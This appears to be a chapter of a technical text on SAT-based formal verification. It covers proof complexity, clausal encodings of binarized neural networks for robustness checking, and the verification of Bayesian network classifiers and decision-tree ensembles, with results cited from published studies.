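A solver can be slow even when a short proof exists. Buss and Nordström report that solvers based on cutting planes handle the pigeonhole problem very efficiently if the input directly encodes the limit of one pigeon per hole. Given the 561 clauses instead, the solvers' usual method produces only resolution steps and takes exponential time. An engineer who writes a capacity limit as pairs of clauses may therefore make an easy problem intractable, even if the clauses are logically correct.

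### New variables

Extended resolution avoids the lower bound in Haken's theorem differently, by allowing new abbreviations in the middle of a proof. These are like the ones in Tseitin's encoding, such as a new variable that stands for "a and b".

Stephen Cook used such abbreviations to give a polynomial-size proof of the pigeonhole principle. His proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the removed pigeon's old hole. New variables describe the new arrangement, in which pigeon i is in hole j if it was there before, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in j. If 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes, resolution shows that 10 would fit into 9, then 9 into 8, and so on down to two pigeons in one hole, which is an immediate contradiction. This takes 330 definitions.

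RAT steps can introduce the same definitions, and Buss and Nordström explain that DRAT and extended resolution can simulate each other with only polynomial growth in proof size. A DRAT certificate can therefore be short even when every resolution proof is very long. But a solver has to choose useful definitions from unlimited possibilities, and nobody has found a good general way to do that. Buss and Nordström describe satisfaction-driven clause learning, a method that found pigeonhole proofs close to the smallest possible size without introducing new variables. Finding them still took exponential time, and the method had not helped on the general problems in solver competitions.

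### Finding and storing a proof

Better proof systems probably can't remove the difficulty entirely. A 1979 theorem by Cook and Robert Reckhow, which Beyersdorff proves in his lectures, shows that some format with certificates checkable in polynomial time has polynomial-size certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas exactly when the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which few theorists expect.

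A solver may run for years on a formula even when the formula has a proof that would fit on a laptop. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller showed in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the combined size of the formula and its shortest proof.

Researchers have nevertheless produced and checked extremely large proofs. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a result about Pythagorean triples with a proof of about 200 terabytes. Heule's 2017 solution of Schur Number Five, another problem in combinatorics, has a proof of two petabytes, which a verified checker confirmed. That proof is more than 400,000 times the size of the largest in Philipp's tests. Few engineering teams could devote that much computing to one safety property.

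Because resolution is refutation-complete, any component that is safe as encoded has a resolution proof of its safety. Searching through every assignment gives a proof of at most about 2ⁿ⁺¹ clauses for n variables. For a component with 100 variables, that limit is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ clauses, so the proof may be too long to find or store. If a solver runs out of time, rewriting the formula may help more than waiting. For instance, capacity limits can be stated as inequalities for a solver that supports counting.

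## Binarized neural networks written as clauses

People wrote the expert-system rules, planning actions and ladder logic in the earlier cases as explicit conditions. A neural network is instead a function with many numerical settings, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. An engineer can't tell what the network will do by reading its weights. Most networks also compute with real or floating-point numbers, so they have either no finite clausal form or an enormous one.

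In a binarized neural network, each neuron outputs a single bit and each weight is +1 or −1. Engineers use these networks on phones and embedded devices because they need little memory and run quickly. Unlike most neural networks, they can be written exactly as a finite set of clauses of usable size, so a SAT solver can prove properties of them.

### A neuron counts true literals

A neuron multiplies each input bit by its weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. It outputs true exactly when the total is at least zero.

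If true counts as 1 and false as 0, then −x equals "not-x" minus 1 for any bit x, so we can remove the negative weights by negating their inputs and subtracting 1 for each. If m of the weights are negative and the bias is b, the total is the number of true literals, minus m, plus b. This is at least zero when the number of true literals is at least m − b. The number of true literals is whole, so we can round m − b up to a whole number k. The neuron's output is therefore true exactly when at least k of its input literals are true.

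For example, suppose the weights are +1, −1 and +1 and the bias is −1. Then m is 1 and k is 2, so the output is true exactly when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true.

Trained networks usually also rescale the total with real-valued constants before testing its sign. Rounding the resulting threshold removes these constants without any approximation, so the neuron can still be written as clauses. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, work through a neuron whose three inputs are each +1 or −1 and whose weights are all +1. It outputs true when 0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.63) + 2 is at least zero, which means that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least −0.87. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the condition holds exactly when at least two inputs are +1.

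### From six clauses to counters

If a neuron has inputs a, b and c, output y and a threshold of two, six clauses describe it completely.

1. not-a or not-b or y
2. not-a or not-c or y
3. not-b or not-c or y
4. a or b or not-y
5. a or c or not-y
6. b or c or not-y

The first three clauses make y true whenever at least two inputs are true. If at least two are false, one of the last three clauses makes y false. If b has a negative weight, we swap "b" and "not-b" throughout.

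The same method works for any neuron, but a neuron with n inputs and threshold k needs one clause for every set of k inputs and another for every set of n − k + 1 inputs. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, that is about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses, the fewest possible without adding variables.

New variables solve the problem, as they did for the alarm with twenty pairs of sensors. Let the counter r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i literals are true. This holds if at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and literal i is true. Four clauses define each counter from the earlier ones, and the last counter, r(n, k), is the neuron's output. The neuron with 100 inputs now needs at most 5,000 counters and about 20,000 clauses. Carsten Sinz, one of the researchers who checked IBM's rules, published this encoding in 2005. As in Tseitin's encoding, the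 inputs determine all the new variables.

To encode a whole network, we use the outputs of each layer of neurons as the inputs of the next. A network that classifies images ends by giving each class a score and choosing the class with the highest. Comparing two scores is another counting problem, because both add up the same bits with weights of +1 or −1. Any bit with the same weight in both scores cancels out, and the remaining bits give a condition of the form "at least k of these literals are true".

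### What robustness means

An engineer still needs a property to prove. Nobody can write down a formula for which images show a 3, so researchers usually prove that an image classifier is robust rather than that it is always correct. A classifier is robust at a given input if its output stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of it. The distance can be the number of flipped pixels for black-and-white images, and is often the largest change in any single pixel's brightness for greyscale ones.

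The negated property is that the new image is within the allowed distance of the original and gets a different class. A limit on the number of flipped pixels is also a count, so it needs no new kind of encoding. If the solver refutes the formula, no permitted change to the original image alters the class the network assigns. A satisfying assignment gives an adversarial input, which is a permitted variant of the image that the network classifies differently.

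### The first exact encoding

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used counters of this kind for what they describe as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network. Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Harald Ruess independently proposed another encoding at about the same time.

The network had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. It correctly classified 95.7 percent of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. On two harder versions, it scored 71 percent with rotated digits and 70 percent with photographs behind the digits. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses.

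For each version, the researchers chose 200 images that the network classified correctly and allowed every pixel's brightness to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 units. Even a limit of 1 unit permits at least 2⁷⁸⁴ altered images, too many to try one by one. However, the network first turned every grey pixel black or white, so only changes to pixels close to the cut-off could affect the classification.

When pixels could change by one unit, the SAT solver Glucose settled 180 of the 200 ordinary digits within the limit of 300 seconds per image, taking an average of 77 seconds on each of those. For the digits on photographs, it settled 191 and proved the network robust on 138. When pixels could change by five units, it settled 104, proving the network robust on three and finding adversarial inputs for the other 101.

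Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. One solver call proposes a changed image and the first layer's outputs for it. Another checks whether those outputs can lead to a wrong answer. If they can't, the solver identifies a set of them that is enough to rule out a wrong answer, and the program excludes that combination from later proposals. This was usually faster than solving the whole formula at once, but it reached an answer for fewer images of ordinary digits.

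### Leaving the neurons whole

The counters make the formula much smaller, but a solver still has to propagate values through thousands of them for each neuron. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) removed the counters by extending the solver MiniSat to handle neurons directly. Their version, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as a single constraint and tracks how many of its input literals are true and how many are false.

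These two numbers are enough for unit propagation. Take the neuron with inputs a, b and c and a threshold of two. Once two inputs are true, the output must be true. If the output is true and a is false, b and c must both be true.

When the solver needs a reason for such a step, it can write it as a clause. For instance, "not-a or not-b or y", one of the six clauses in the direct encoding, gives the reason y is true when a and b are. The solver therefore works as if it had the whole direct encoding, which has 10²⁹ clauses for a large neuron, but writes down only the clauses it uses.

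One test used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. On the same 40 MNIST images, MiniSat with counters averaged 226 seconds per image and MiniSatCS averaged 0.66.

Jia and Rinard also changed the training to make the networks easier to verify. They set many weights to zero, which removes inputs from neurons, and penalised large thresholds. For one large MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to under 3 and the average solving time from more than 40 minutes to five milliseconds. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9 to 96.3 percent. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 53.9 to 35.2 percent.

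These short solving times made it possible to check every test image and measure verifiable accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which it is provably robust. The large MNIST network reached 77.6 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard attack, which uses the network's gradients to look for harmful changes, had failed to fool it on 87.9 percent of images. The attack therefore missed an existing adversarial input for about one image in ten, so relying on it alone would have overestimated the network's robustness.

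On CIFAR10, the best verifiable accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 was 22.6 percent, from a network that classified only 35 percent of unaltered images correctly. Real-valued networks of the same shape did better on unaltered images but took hundreds to thousands of times longer to verify. Jia and Rinard copied those figures from an earlier paper instead of running both methods on the same machine.

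### Certificates with neuron steps

MiniSatCS can't produce an unsatisfiability certificate, because the usual formats have no step for reasoning about a neuron. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built CryptoMiniSat-BNN, a solver that also handles neurons directly, along with a certificate format and a verified checker for that format.

The new format lets the solver add a clause that follows from one neuron. Suppose x₄ is true exactly when at least two of "x₁", "not-x₂" and "x₃" are true, and the solver already has the clause "not-x₄". It may then add "not-x₁ or not-x₃" with a hint that names the neuron and the clause "not-x₄". The checker assumes that x₁ and x₃ are both true. Two of the neuron's three literals are then true, so x₄ must be true. This contradicts "not-x₄", so the checker accepts the step. The remaining steps are mostly the usual ones for clauses.

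The checker's proof of correctness extends down to its machine code. Since the checker reads each neuron as an "at least k" condition, users don't have to trust a program that translates these conditions into clauses. They still have to trust the program that turns the trained weights and scaling constants into thresholds, and they have to make sure the deployed network uses the same thresholds.

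Yang and colleagues tested the system on 960 robustness queries from the study by Baluta and colleagues. The networks in these queries classified MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. They had one to three hidden layers, the largest with 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Of the formulas, 125 were unsatisfiable. The team compared three ways of proving unsatisfiability, with a limit of 500 seconds for each tool.

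| How the solver receives the neurons | Formulas refuted | Refutations certified |
|---|---|---|
| As neurons | 125 | 124 |
| As clauses with extra variables | 77 | 77 |
| As inequalities over 0/1 variables | 123 | 67 |

The second route used CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, and a verified checker. The third used RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver that reasons with inequalities in the style of cutting planes. RoundingSat refuted nearly every formula, but its checker, VeriPB, could confirm only about half of the proofs in time, which limits the solver's usefulness for safety arguments that rely on certificates.

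### A bug in the solver's counting

While building the system, the researchers found a bug in their solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint to keep it in "at least" form. For example, "at least two of a, b and c" is false exactly when at least two of not-a, not-b and not-c are true. The solver negated the input literals correctly but did not update the lists it used to decide whether a new assignment made a literal true or false.

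Suppose y is false in this example and a becomes false. One of the two required literals, "not-a", is now true, so either b or c, but not both, may still be true. With the outdated list, the solver counts "not-a" as false and concludes that both "not-b" and "not-c" must be true. This excludes the valid case in which b is true and c is false. If the only adversarial input depended on that case, the solver could report "unsatisfiable" for a network that is not robust.

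According to Yang and colleagues, the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing, but running the benchmark through the certification system exposed it. A checker can catch this kind of wrong inference wherever it appears in a certificate. In the example, the solver would have to justify the clause "y or a or not-b". The checker would assume that y and a are false and b is true, find no contradiction, and reject the step.

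### When most networks fail

The other 835 formulas, or 87 percent, had satisfying assignments. Exact verification therefore mostly proved that these networks were not robust.

These failures have several possible causes. The unhardened networks classified only 76 to 88 percent of test digits correctly, and flipping two pixels changes a 100-pixel image more than it changes a photograph. Baluta and colleagues also argue that adversarial inputs are unsurprising in any classifier that makes statistical errors, so finding one is not very informative. They propose counting the adversarial inputs instead.

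Counting adversarial inputs distinguishes between networks that would all fail a yes/no test. With up to two flipped pixels, an image has 5,051 possible versions, including the original. The least accurate network, at 76 percent, misclassified an average of 561 versions per image, and the most accurate, at 88 percent, misclassified 664. The researchers then retrained the networks on adversarial inputs, a common defence. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network had more adversarial inputs than the original. For the network with a single hidden layer, one version of the defence raised the average from 561 to 942. A yes/no check on the same images could easily have missed these increases, because it gives the same answer whether an image has one adversarial input or a thousand.

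### Counting with random parity constraints

Listing every solution is impractical when there are billions, so the researchers used an approximate counter that calls a SAT solver. The counter adds random parity constraints, each requiring an odd (or even) number of certain variables to be true. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. When few enough remain, the solver lists them all, and the counter doubles their number once for each added constraint. If 30 solutions remain after ten constraints, for example, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁰, or 30,720.

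With the settings in both studies, the estimate has at least an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. On one set of formulas, Baluta and colleagues found that reducing this factor to 1.1 multiplied the running time by up to about 26 but hardly changed the estimates.

A certificate for a count has to show that the listed solutions are correct and that the solver missed none. The listed solutions are easy to check. To show that none are missing, the solver excludes the solutions it has listed and proves that the remaining formula is unsatisfiable. Yang and colleagues extended their certificates to include this proof, and proved in Isabelle/HOL that the method's estimates are accurate with the stated probability. The certificate does not prove that a particular estimate is accurate, because an unlucky choice of random constraints can produce a bad one.

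Within 5,000 seconds per tool, the new system produced certified counts for 827 of the 960 queries (86 percent). The earlier system, which received the neurons as clauses, produced them for 41 (4 percent). Its certificates were extremely large because they had to record a value for every extra variable in each solution.

However, this benchmark is a weak test of whether a solver is needed. In 600 of the 960 queries, at most two pixels could change, so a short program could run the network on all 5,051 possible images and count the errors exactly. Even with five flipped pixels, an ordinary computer should be able to check all of the roughly 75 million images in minutes for networks this small. The results are good evidence that the new method beats other SAT-based methods, but the reason to use any of these methods is to check other properties that involve far more inputs.

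### Harder networks and newer methods

Larger networks will not always be as manageable, because verifying a binarized network is as hard as SAT itself. This is easy to show if weights may also be zero, as in Jia and Rinard's networks. A clause is then a neuron with a threshold of one, so a formula of m clauses becomes m such neurons, followed by one that outputs true only when all m do. This network can output true exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For instance, the formula about eleven pigeons and ten holes becomes a network with 110 inputs and 562 neurons, though training is unlikely to produce that network.

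Some restricted questions are easier. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) consider partly covered images. In the case they study, the network's output changes only at certain values of the covering colour, so robustness can be checked in polynomial time.

Other recent work replaces the refutation with a search for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) expresses this as minimising a quadratic function of bits, with penalties for breaking the network's rules. Special-purpose machines can search for low values of such functions, and *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) applies one type to networks with two output classes. An adversarial input found this way is as good as one from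 a SAT solver, but a search that finds nothing proves robustness only if the method also shows that it has ruled out every case.

### Robust around one image

Even a certified proof of robustness is a fairly weak safety result. It covers one image and the permitted changes to it, so a vehicle's camera would need a new proof for every frame. It also shows only that the answer stays the same, so a network that labels every image a 3 would be perfectly robust. Verifiable accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

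The number of flipped pixels can be a misleading measure of how different two images are. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel may flip many pixels without changing what a person reads, and the proof usually won't cover the shifted image. But in a 10 by 10 image, a few flipped pixels may turn one digit into another, and the network should then change its answer.

An engineer also can't fix this by requiring robustness at every possible image. If we start with an image that the network classifies as a 3 and flip one pixel at a time until it becomes an image classified as an 8, the answer must change at some step. The network is not robust to a single flipped pixel there. The same is true of any classifier that gives more than one answer. Robustness therefore makes sense only around particular inputs that someone has chosen.

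The encoding can also express properties other than robustness, though Narodytska and colleagues tested only robustness in their experiments. They show how to write the claim that two networks give the same answer on every valid input, which would be useful after an engineer has compressed a network to fit a small device.

Baluta and colleagues tested two properties over much larger sets of inputs. They first took networks that an attacker had trained to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image, and tested how often the pattern produced that answer across all 2⁹⁶ ways of filling in the rest of the image. They then took a network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested how often the prediction changed when only the person's gender, race or marital status did, over 2⁶⁶ inputs. No program could try that many cases one by one, but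 their counter returned an estimate within 24 hours for about 95 percent of these formulas.

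## Bayesian networks and decision trees compiled to clauses

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, such as a disease, its causes and its symptoms, with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Every variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Experts can fill in the tables, or a program can estimate them from data. Another program can then compute the probability of the disease from a patient's symptoms.

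A Bayesian network computes real-valued probabilities, but many users need only a yes or no answer, which depends on whether the probability reaches a fixed threshold. If each input variable has finitely many values, there are finitely many combinations of values, and each gets one answer. The classifier is therefore a finite decision function, which clauses can describe exactly.

### A loan decision in four rows

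Suppose a bank uses two yes/no features, a steady job and savings, to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Half of its past borrowers repaid. Of those, 80 percent had a steady job and 60 percent had savings. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 40 percent had a steady job and 30 percent had savings. The bank's Bayesian network treats the two features as independent within each group, which makes it a naive Bayes classifier.

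For an applicant with a job but no savings, multiplying the probabilities for each group gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 for repaying and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14 for defaulting, so the probability of repayment is 0.16/0.30, or about 53 percent. The bank lends if the probability is at least 60 percent.

| Job | Savings | Probability of repayment | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80% | yes |
| yes | no | 53% | no |
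| no | yes | 40% | no |
| no | no | 16% | no |

Each row gives one clause. The second row, for instance, becomes "not-job or savings or not-lend". The four clauses simplify to three.

1. not-lend or job
2. not-lend or savings
3. lend or not-job or not-savings

The bank now wants to prove a monotonicity property, that having savings never turns an approval into a refusal. The property compares two applicants who differ only in their savings, so the formula needs two copies of the classifier. In the negated property, the first applicant has no savings and gets the loan, while the second has savings and doesn't. Resolving "lend" with clause 2 in the first copy gives "savings", which contradicts "not-savings", so the property holds.

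The proof covers only one threshold, so a bank that changes its threshold needs a new formula and a new proof. At 50 percent, the same network approves everyone with a job, and savings make no difference. At 35 percent, either a job or savings is enough.

If the network also has an arrow from job to savings, it might approve an applicant who has only a job and refuse one who has both a job and savings. This could occur if the data happened to include many defaulters with both. The solver would then return the two applicants as a counterexample.

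### From tables to diagrams

The table doubles in size with every new yes/no feature, but a decision diagram is often much smaller. A decision diagram is a graph that tests one feature at each node, follows the edge for that feature's value, and ends at "yes" or "no". Two paths can merge at the same node if each combination of values for the remaining features would lead both to the same decision.

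For example, suppose 20 features have equal weight, so that the decision depends only on how many are present. After five tests there are 32 possible sets of answers but only six counts, so the diagram needs at most six nodes at that level. The whole diagram has at most 210 test nodes, while the table has 1,048,576 rows.

*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) gives an algorithm that converts any naive Bayes classifier into a diagram of this kind. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gives an algorithm for Bayesian network classifiers, with guarantees on compilation time and the size of the result.

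In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) used the 2019 algorithm and then translated the diagram into CNF. Every feature value, node and edge gets its own variable. A node is active, meaning its variable is true, when the path for the current input passes through it. The clauses make the path start at the top node and leave each node along the edge that matches the feature's value. Further clauses help the solver reach contradictions faster by allowing only one active node at each level and requiring every active node except the first to have an active incoming edge.

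The researchers tested five networks from a public repository with the solver MiniSat. The two largest are *alarm*, for monitoring patients, and *win95pts*, for troubleshooting printers. For each network, they averaged the time over 20 random queries.

| Network | Variables | Diagram nodes | Clauses | Compilation (seconds) | Average query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admission | 3 | 3 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
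| asia | 8 | 3 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| child | 20 | 41 | 1,236 | 4.5 | 0.018 |
| alarm | 37 | 142 | 4,316 | 220 | 6.6 |
| win95pts | 76 | 260 | 6,257 | 280 | 3.4 |

Translating a diagram into clauses took at most 0.02 seconds. Nearly all the preparation time went into compilation, which an engineer needs to do only once for each network.

### Rules, monotonicity and ten credit models

Stepka and colleagues defined two types of query. The first checks an if-then rule, such as "if income is at least medium and debt is low, the answer is positive". Each condition becomes a clause listing its allowed values, and another clause sets the answer to negative.

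The second type checks monotonicity for features with several ordered values. It uses three copies of the classifier, with the feature's value rising from each copy to the next, and looks for answers that go yes-no-yes or no-yes-no. If the solver refutes both patterns, the answer changes at most once as the feature rises. This is weaker than the bank's property because it allows a change in either direction. A model that always penalised savings would pass, and a yes/no feature would always pass because it has only two values.

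To test the queries, the researchers trained ten networks on a dataset of 10,000 credit records. They wrote 11 rules describing applicants whom a network should rate as creditworthy, although two of the rules are identical as printed. Only 17 of the 110 checks succeeded. The best network satisfied seven rules, and five networks satisfied none. Accuracy on test data predicted these results poorly. It ranged only from 68.1 to 72.4 percent, and one of the most accurate networks violated every rule.

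The monotonicity query concerned a debt-free applicant with a high net worth, steady work in a medium-income profession, and an excellent record of paying on time. The network should not rate this person creditworthy with poor or wealthy assets but uncreditworthy with average ones. Seven networks passed, including all five that had violated every rule. The three that failed included the one that had satisfied the most rules. A network that rated everybody uncreditworthy would also violate every rule and pass this check, so an engineer needs both types of query.

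The three failures are harder to interpret than the seven passes. The query fixes five of the other features, but the published pseudocode has no clause requiring the remaining five, which include age and income, to match across the three copies. Unless the software adds this condition, a counterexample might compare three applicants of different ages and incomes, whose ratings could reasonably differ. The passes hold even if it doesn't, because leaving out a condition only makes a property harder to prove.

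When a check fails, the solver can find more counterexamples by excluding each one it has found and searching again. For one broken rule, Stepka and colleagues show two applicants without debt whom the best network refused, and mark the features that did not affect the refusal. Each counterexample therefore represents a group of applicants.

### Checking the diagram directly

Once the diagram exists, these queries may not need a SAT solver. To check an if-then rule, a program can start at the top node, follow only the edges the rule allows, and see whether it can reach "no". This takes time proportional to the diagram's size. For classifiers with yes/no features, deciding monotonicity takes time quadratic in the diagram's size, according to *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche,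 2018) uses compiled diagrams to verify classifiers from medical diagnosis and educational assessment.

The better reason to use clauses is that an engineer can combine them with those of other components. For example, if the bank also has fixed rules about who may borrow, one formula can cover both the network and the rules.

### When the diagram grows too large

Compilation does much of the difficult computation in advance. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) proves that deciding monotonicity directly from a network is complete for the complexity class coNP^PP, which theorists believe is much harder than SAT. This is partly because computing the probability for even one input can require summing over an enormous number of cases for the unobserved variables. The paper also describes an algorithm that found a violation of monotonicity in a real oncology network.

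A diagram can also be too large to store. Suppose a classifier compares two banks of 20 yes/no sensors and answers "yes" if every sensor agrees with its partner. If the diagram tests each sensor right after its partner, it needs only 60 nodes, three per pair. If it tests the whole first bank before the second, it needs at least 2²⁰ nodes, one for each possible combination of readings from the first bank. For some functions, every order produces a diagram of exponential size. An engineer can then try encoding the probability calculation itself, but that formula may also be very hard to solve.

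### What the answer leaves out

The diagram records each decision but not the probability behind it. Applicants with a 61 percent and a 99 percent chance of repaying both become "yes", although a loan officer might want to look more closely at the first. A doctor can't use the clauses to find out how likely a disease is.

The proof also can't show that the original probabilities were right. If a recession halves the repayment rate, the bank's classifier will still satisfy its monotonicity property while approving many bad loans. The bank can detect this only by comparing the classifier's predictions with what borrowers do. The bank also has to trust the compiler, as it would a grounder or a planning encoder.

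### Decision trees and real-valued inputs

A decision tree already has the form of a diagram, so it needs no compilation. Each internal node tests one feature against a threshold, for example "income below 30,000", and each leaf gives an answer. The path to a leaf is therefore an "and" of threshold tests. The features may be real numbers, but the tree uses only the results of finitely many tests, so it has an exact abstraction like the thermostat's.

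*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two small trees. One feature has thresholds at 3 and 4, and the other at 2 and 3. These thresholds split each feature's range into three intervals, which makes nine regions, and the trees' outputs are constant within each region. Four yes/no variables describe the test results. The clause "not-(below 3) or (below 4)" rules out the impossible case where the first feature is below 3 but not below 4, and a similar clause does this for the second feature.

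A single decision tree is easy to check because we can look at its leaves separately. The path to a leaf limits each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use these boxes in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) to find the smallest change to an input that alters the tree's answer. Their algorithm measures the distance from the input to every box with a different answer and takes the shortest distance. It runs in time proportional to the size of the tree.

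### Why ensembles are hard

Engineers usually combine many trees into an ensemble because one tree is rarely accurate enough. In some ensembles the trees vote, while in others, such as gradient-boosted trees, each tree outputs a number and the sign of the sum gives the answer.

A program can no longer check each leaf separately, since the answer depends on one leaf from every tree. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, but many may remain. Chen and colleagues show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of features is fixed and small. In general, it is NP-complete.

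*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that deciding whether a tree ensemble can output a positive number is NP-hard by turning a SAT formula into an ensemble. Each of the m clauses becomes a small tree that tests the clause's variables and outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. If every clause is true, the total is m. If any clause is false, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The ensemble can therefore output a positive number exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

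*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) makes a similar argument about voting. It adds k − 1 trees that always vote "no" to k clause trees, so "yes" can win only if all k clause trees vote for it. The paper also shows that a single tree that behaves the same as an ensemble may need to be as deep as the original trees' depths combined, which for 100 trees of depth five is 500.

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show that it is hard to decide whether changing a chosen feature can change an ensemble's answer while the other features stay the same, even when every tree makes only one test. They prove this by a reduction from the subset-sum problem. To find out whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11, we give each number a tree that outputs either the number or 0. The chosen feature controls a fourth tree,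 which outputs −11.5 or −10.5. Changing that feature changes the sign of the total only if the other trees' outputs add up to exactly 11, as 3, 0 and 8 do.

Ensembles can still be written as a finite set of clauses. A vote is an "at least k" condition, like a binarized neuron, and sums need a weighted version. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) used inequalities over 0/1 variables in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. Compiling the whole ensemble into one diagram is less practical. Naik and colleagues found it cumbersome, so they split the problem into parts and combined approximate counts.

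*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification takes from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and that the time grows exponentially with the size of the model. The choice of solver also affects the time. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for places where a small increase in one feature makes the output rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Like the monotonicity query for Bayesian networks, their search uses three copies of the model. They found one such place in a model for diagnosing breast cancer, and three oncologists confirmed that it was an anomaly.

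On ten of the 15 models, the SMT solver Z3 reached the 5,000-second time limit for every feature tested. Gurobi, a program for optimisation with whole-number variables, finished for most features. However, Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances, so its report that no solution exists is weaker evidence than a refutation with a certificate.

### An earthquake model

Z3 did much better on a model with only four features. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) checked models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, usually towards a riverbank or similar drop. The training data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The main model had 100 boosted trees with 2,380 leaves in total, and was 82.5 percent accurate on test data. Kumar wrote four specifications.

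- A: If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model does not predict sliding.
- B: Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- C: If the site is more than 2.5 kilometres from a drop and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model does not predict sliding.
- D: The same as C, but only for nearly flat ground.

Z3 treats each tree as a nested if-then-else expression and adds up the results with linear arithmetic. In a small example of Kumar's, the model has two trees. When groundwater is deep, the first tree outputs either −0.1 or 0.05. The second outputs 0.2 close to a drop and −0.3 elsewhere. The solver finds that 0.05 and 0.2 can occur together, which makes the total positive, so the model can predict sliding even when groundwater is deep.

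The full model violated all four specifications, and Z3 found each violation in less than a second, taking 0.19 seconds for specification C. Kumar also tested the model on a regular grid of 1.6 billion points, which took 184 seconds and found no violation of C. The model violated C only on nearly flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a drop, a strip narrower than the grid's spacing.

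A better-designed test could have found it. The trees contain 2,280 threshold tests, which divide the four-dimensional input space into at most about 10¹¹ regions. Checking one point in each region would answer every question of this kind exactly, and would take about three and a half hours at the grid's speed. With ten features, though, the same number of threshold tests could create 4 × 10²³ regions, which is far too many to check this way.

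Kumar then retrained the model with constraints that made every tree respond to shaking, groundwater and distance in the expected direction. This made specification B provable but not the others, and accuracy fell to 69.3 percent. Checking B on the whole ensemble took 480 seconds because the formula needed two copies of the ensemble. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total, and this is enough to prove B because a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases. Checking trees separately can't prove that every monotonic ensemble is monotonic, since a rise in one tree may cancel a fall in another.

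The most compliant model was of a different type, which adds up separate functions for single features and pairs of features. With constraints on all four features, it satisfied B, C and D but narrowly violated A, giving a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres a 50.3 percent chance of sliding. It was 67.2 percent accurate. None of the 33 models that Kumar trained was both more than 80 percent accurate and fully compliant.

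The constrained models avoid certain implausible predictions but make more wrong predictions overall, so they aren't necessarily safer. Kumar chose the thresholds for Christchurch, and another site might need different ones. As Kumar notes, the guarantee is about the model and doesn't show that its predictions about the ground are correct.

Counterexamples can also be unrealistic. Varshney and colleagues show two meaningless blobs that an ensemble classifies as 3 and 8. Their tool, which handles ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth eight, therefore guides the search towards inputs that resemble the training data. The resulting counterexamples are more useful for repairing a model. But if the search excludes unusual inputs completely, a refutation no longer covers them, and they may be the ones that cause accidents.

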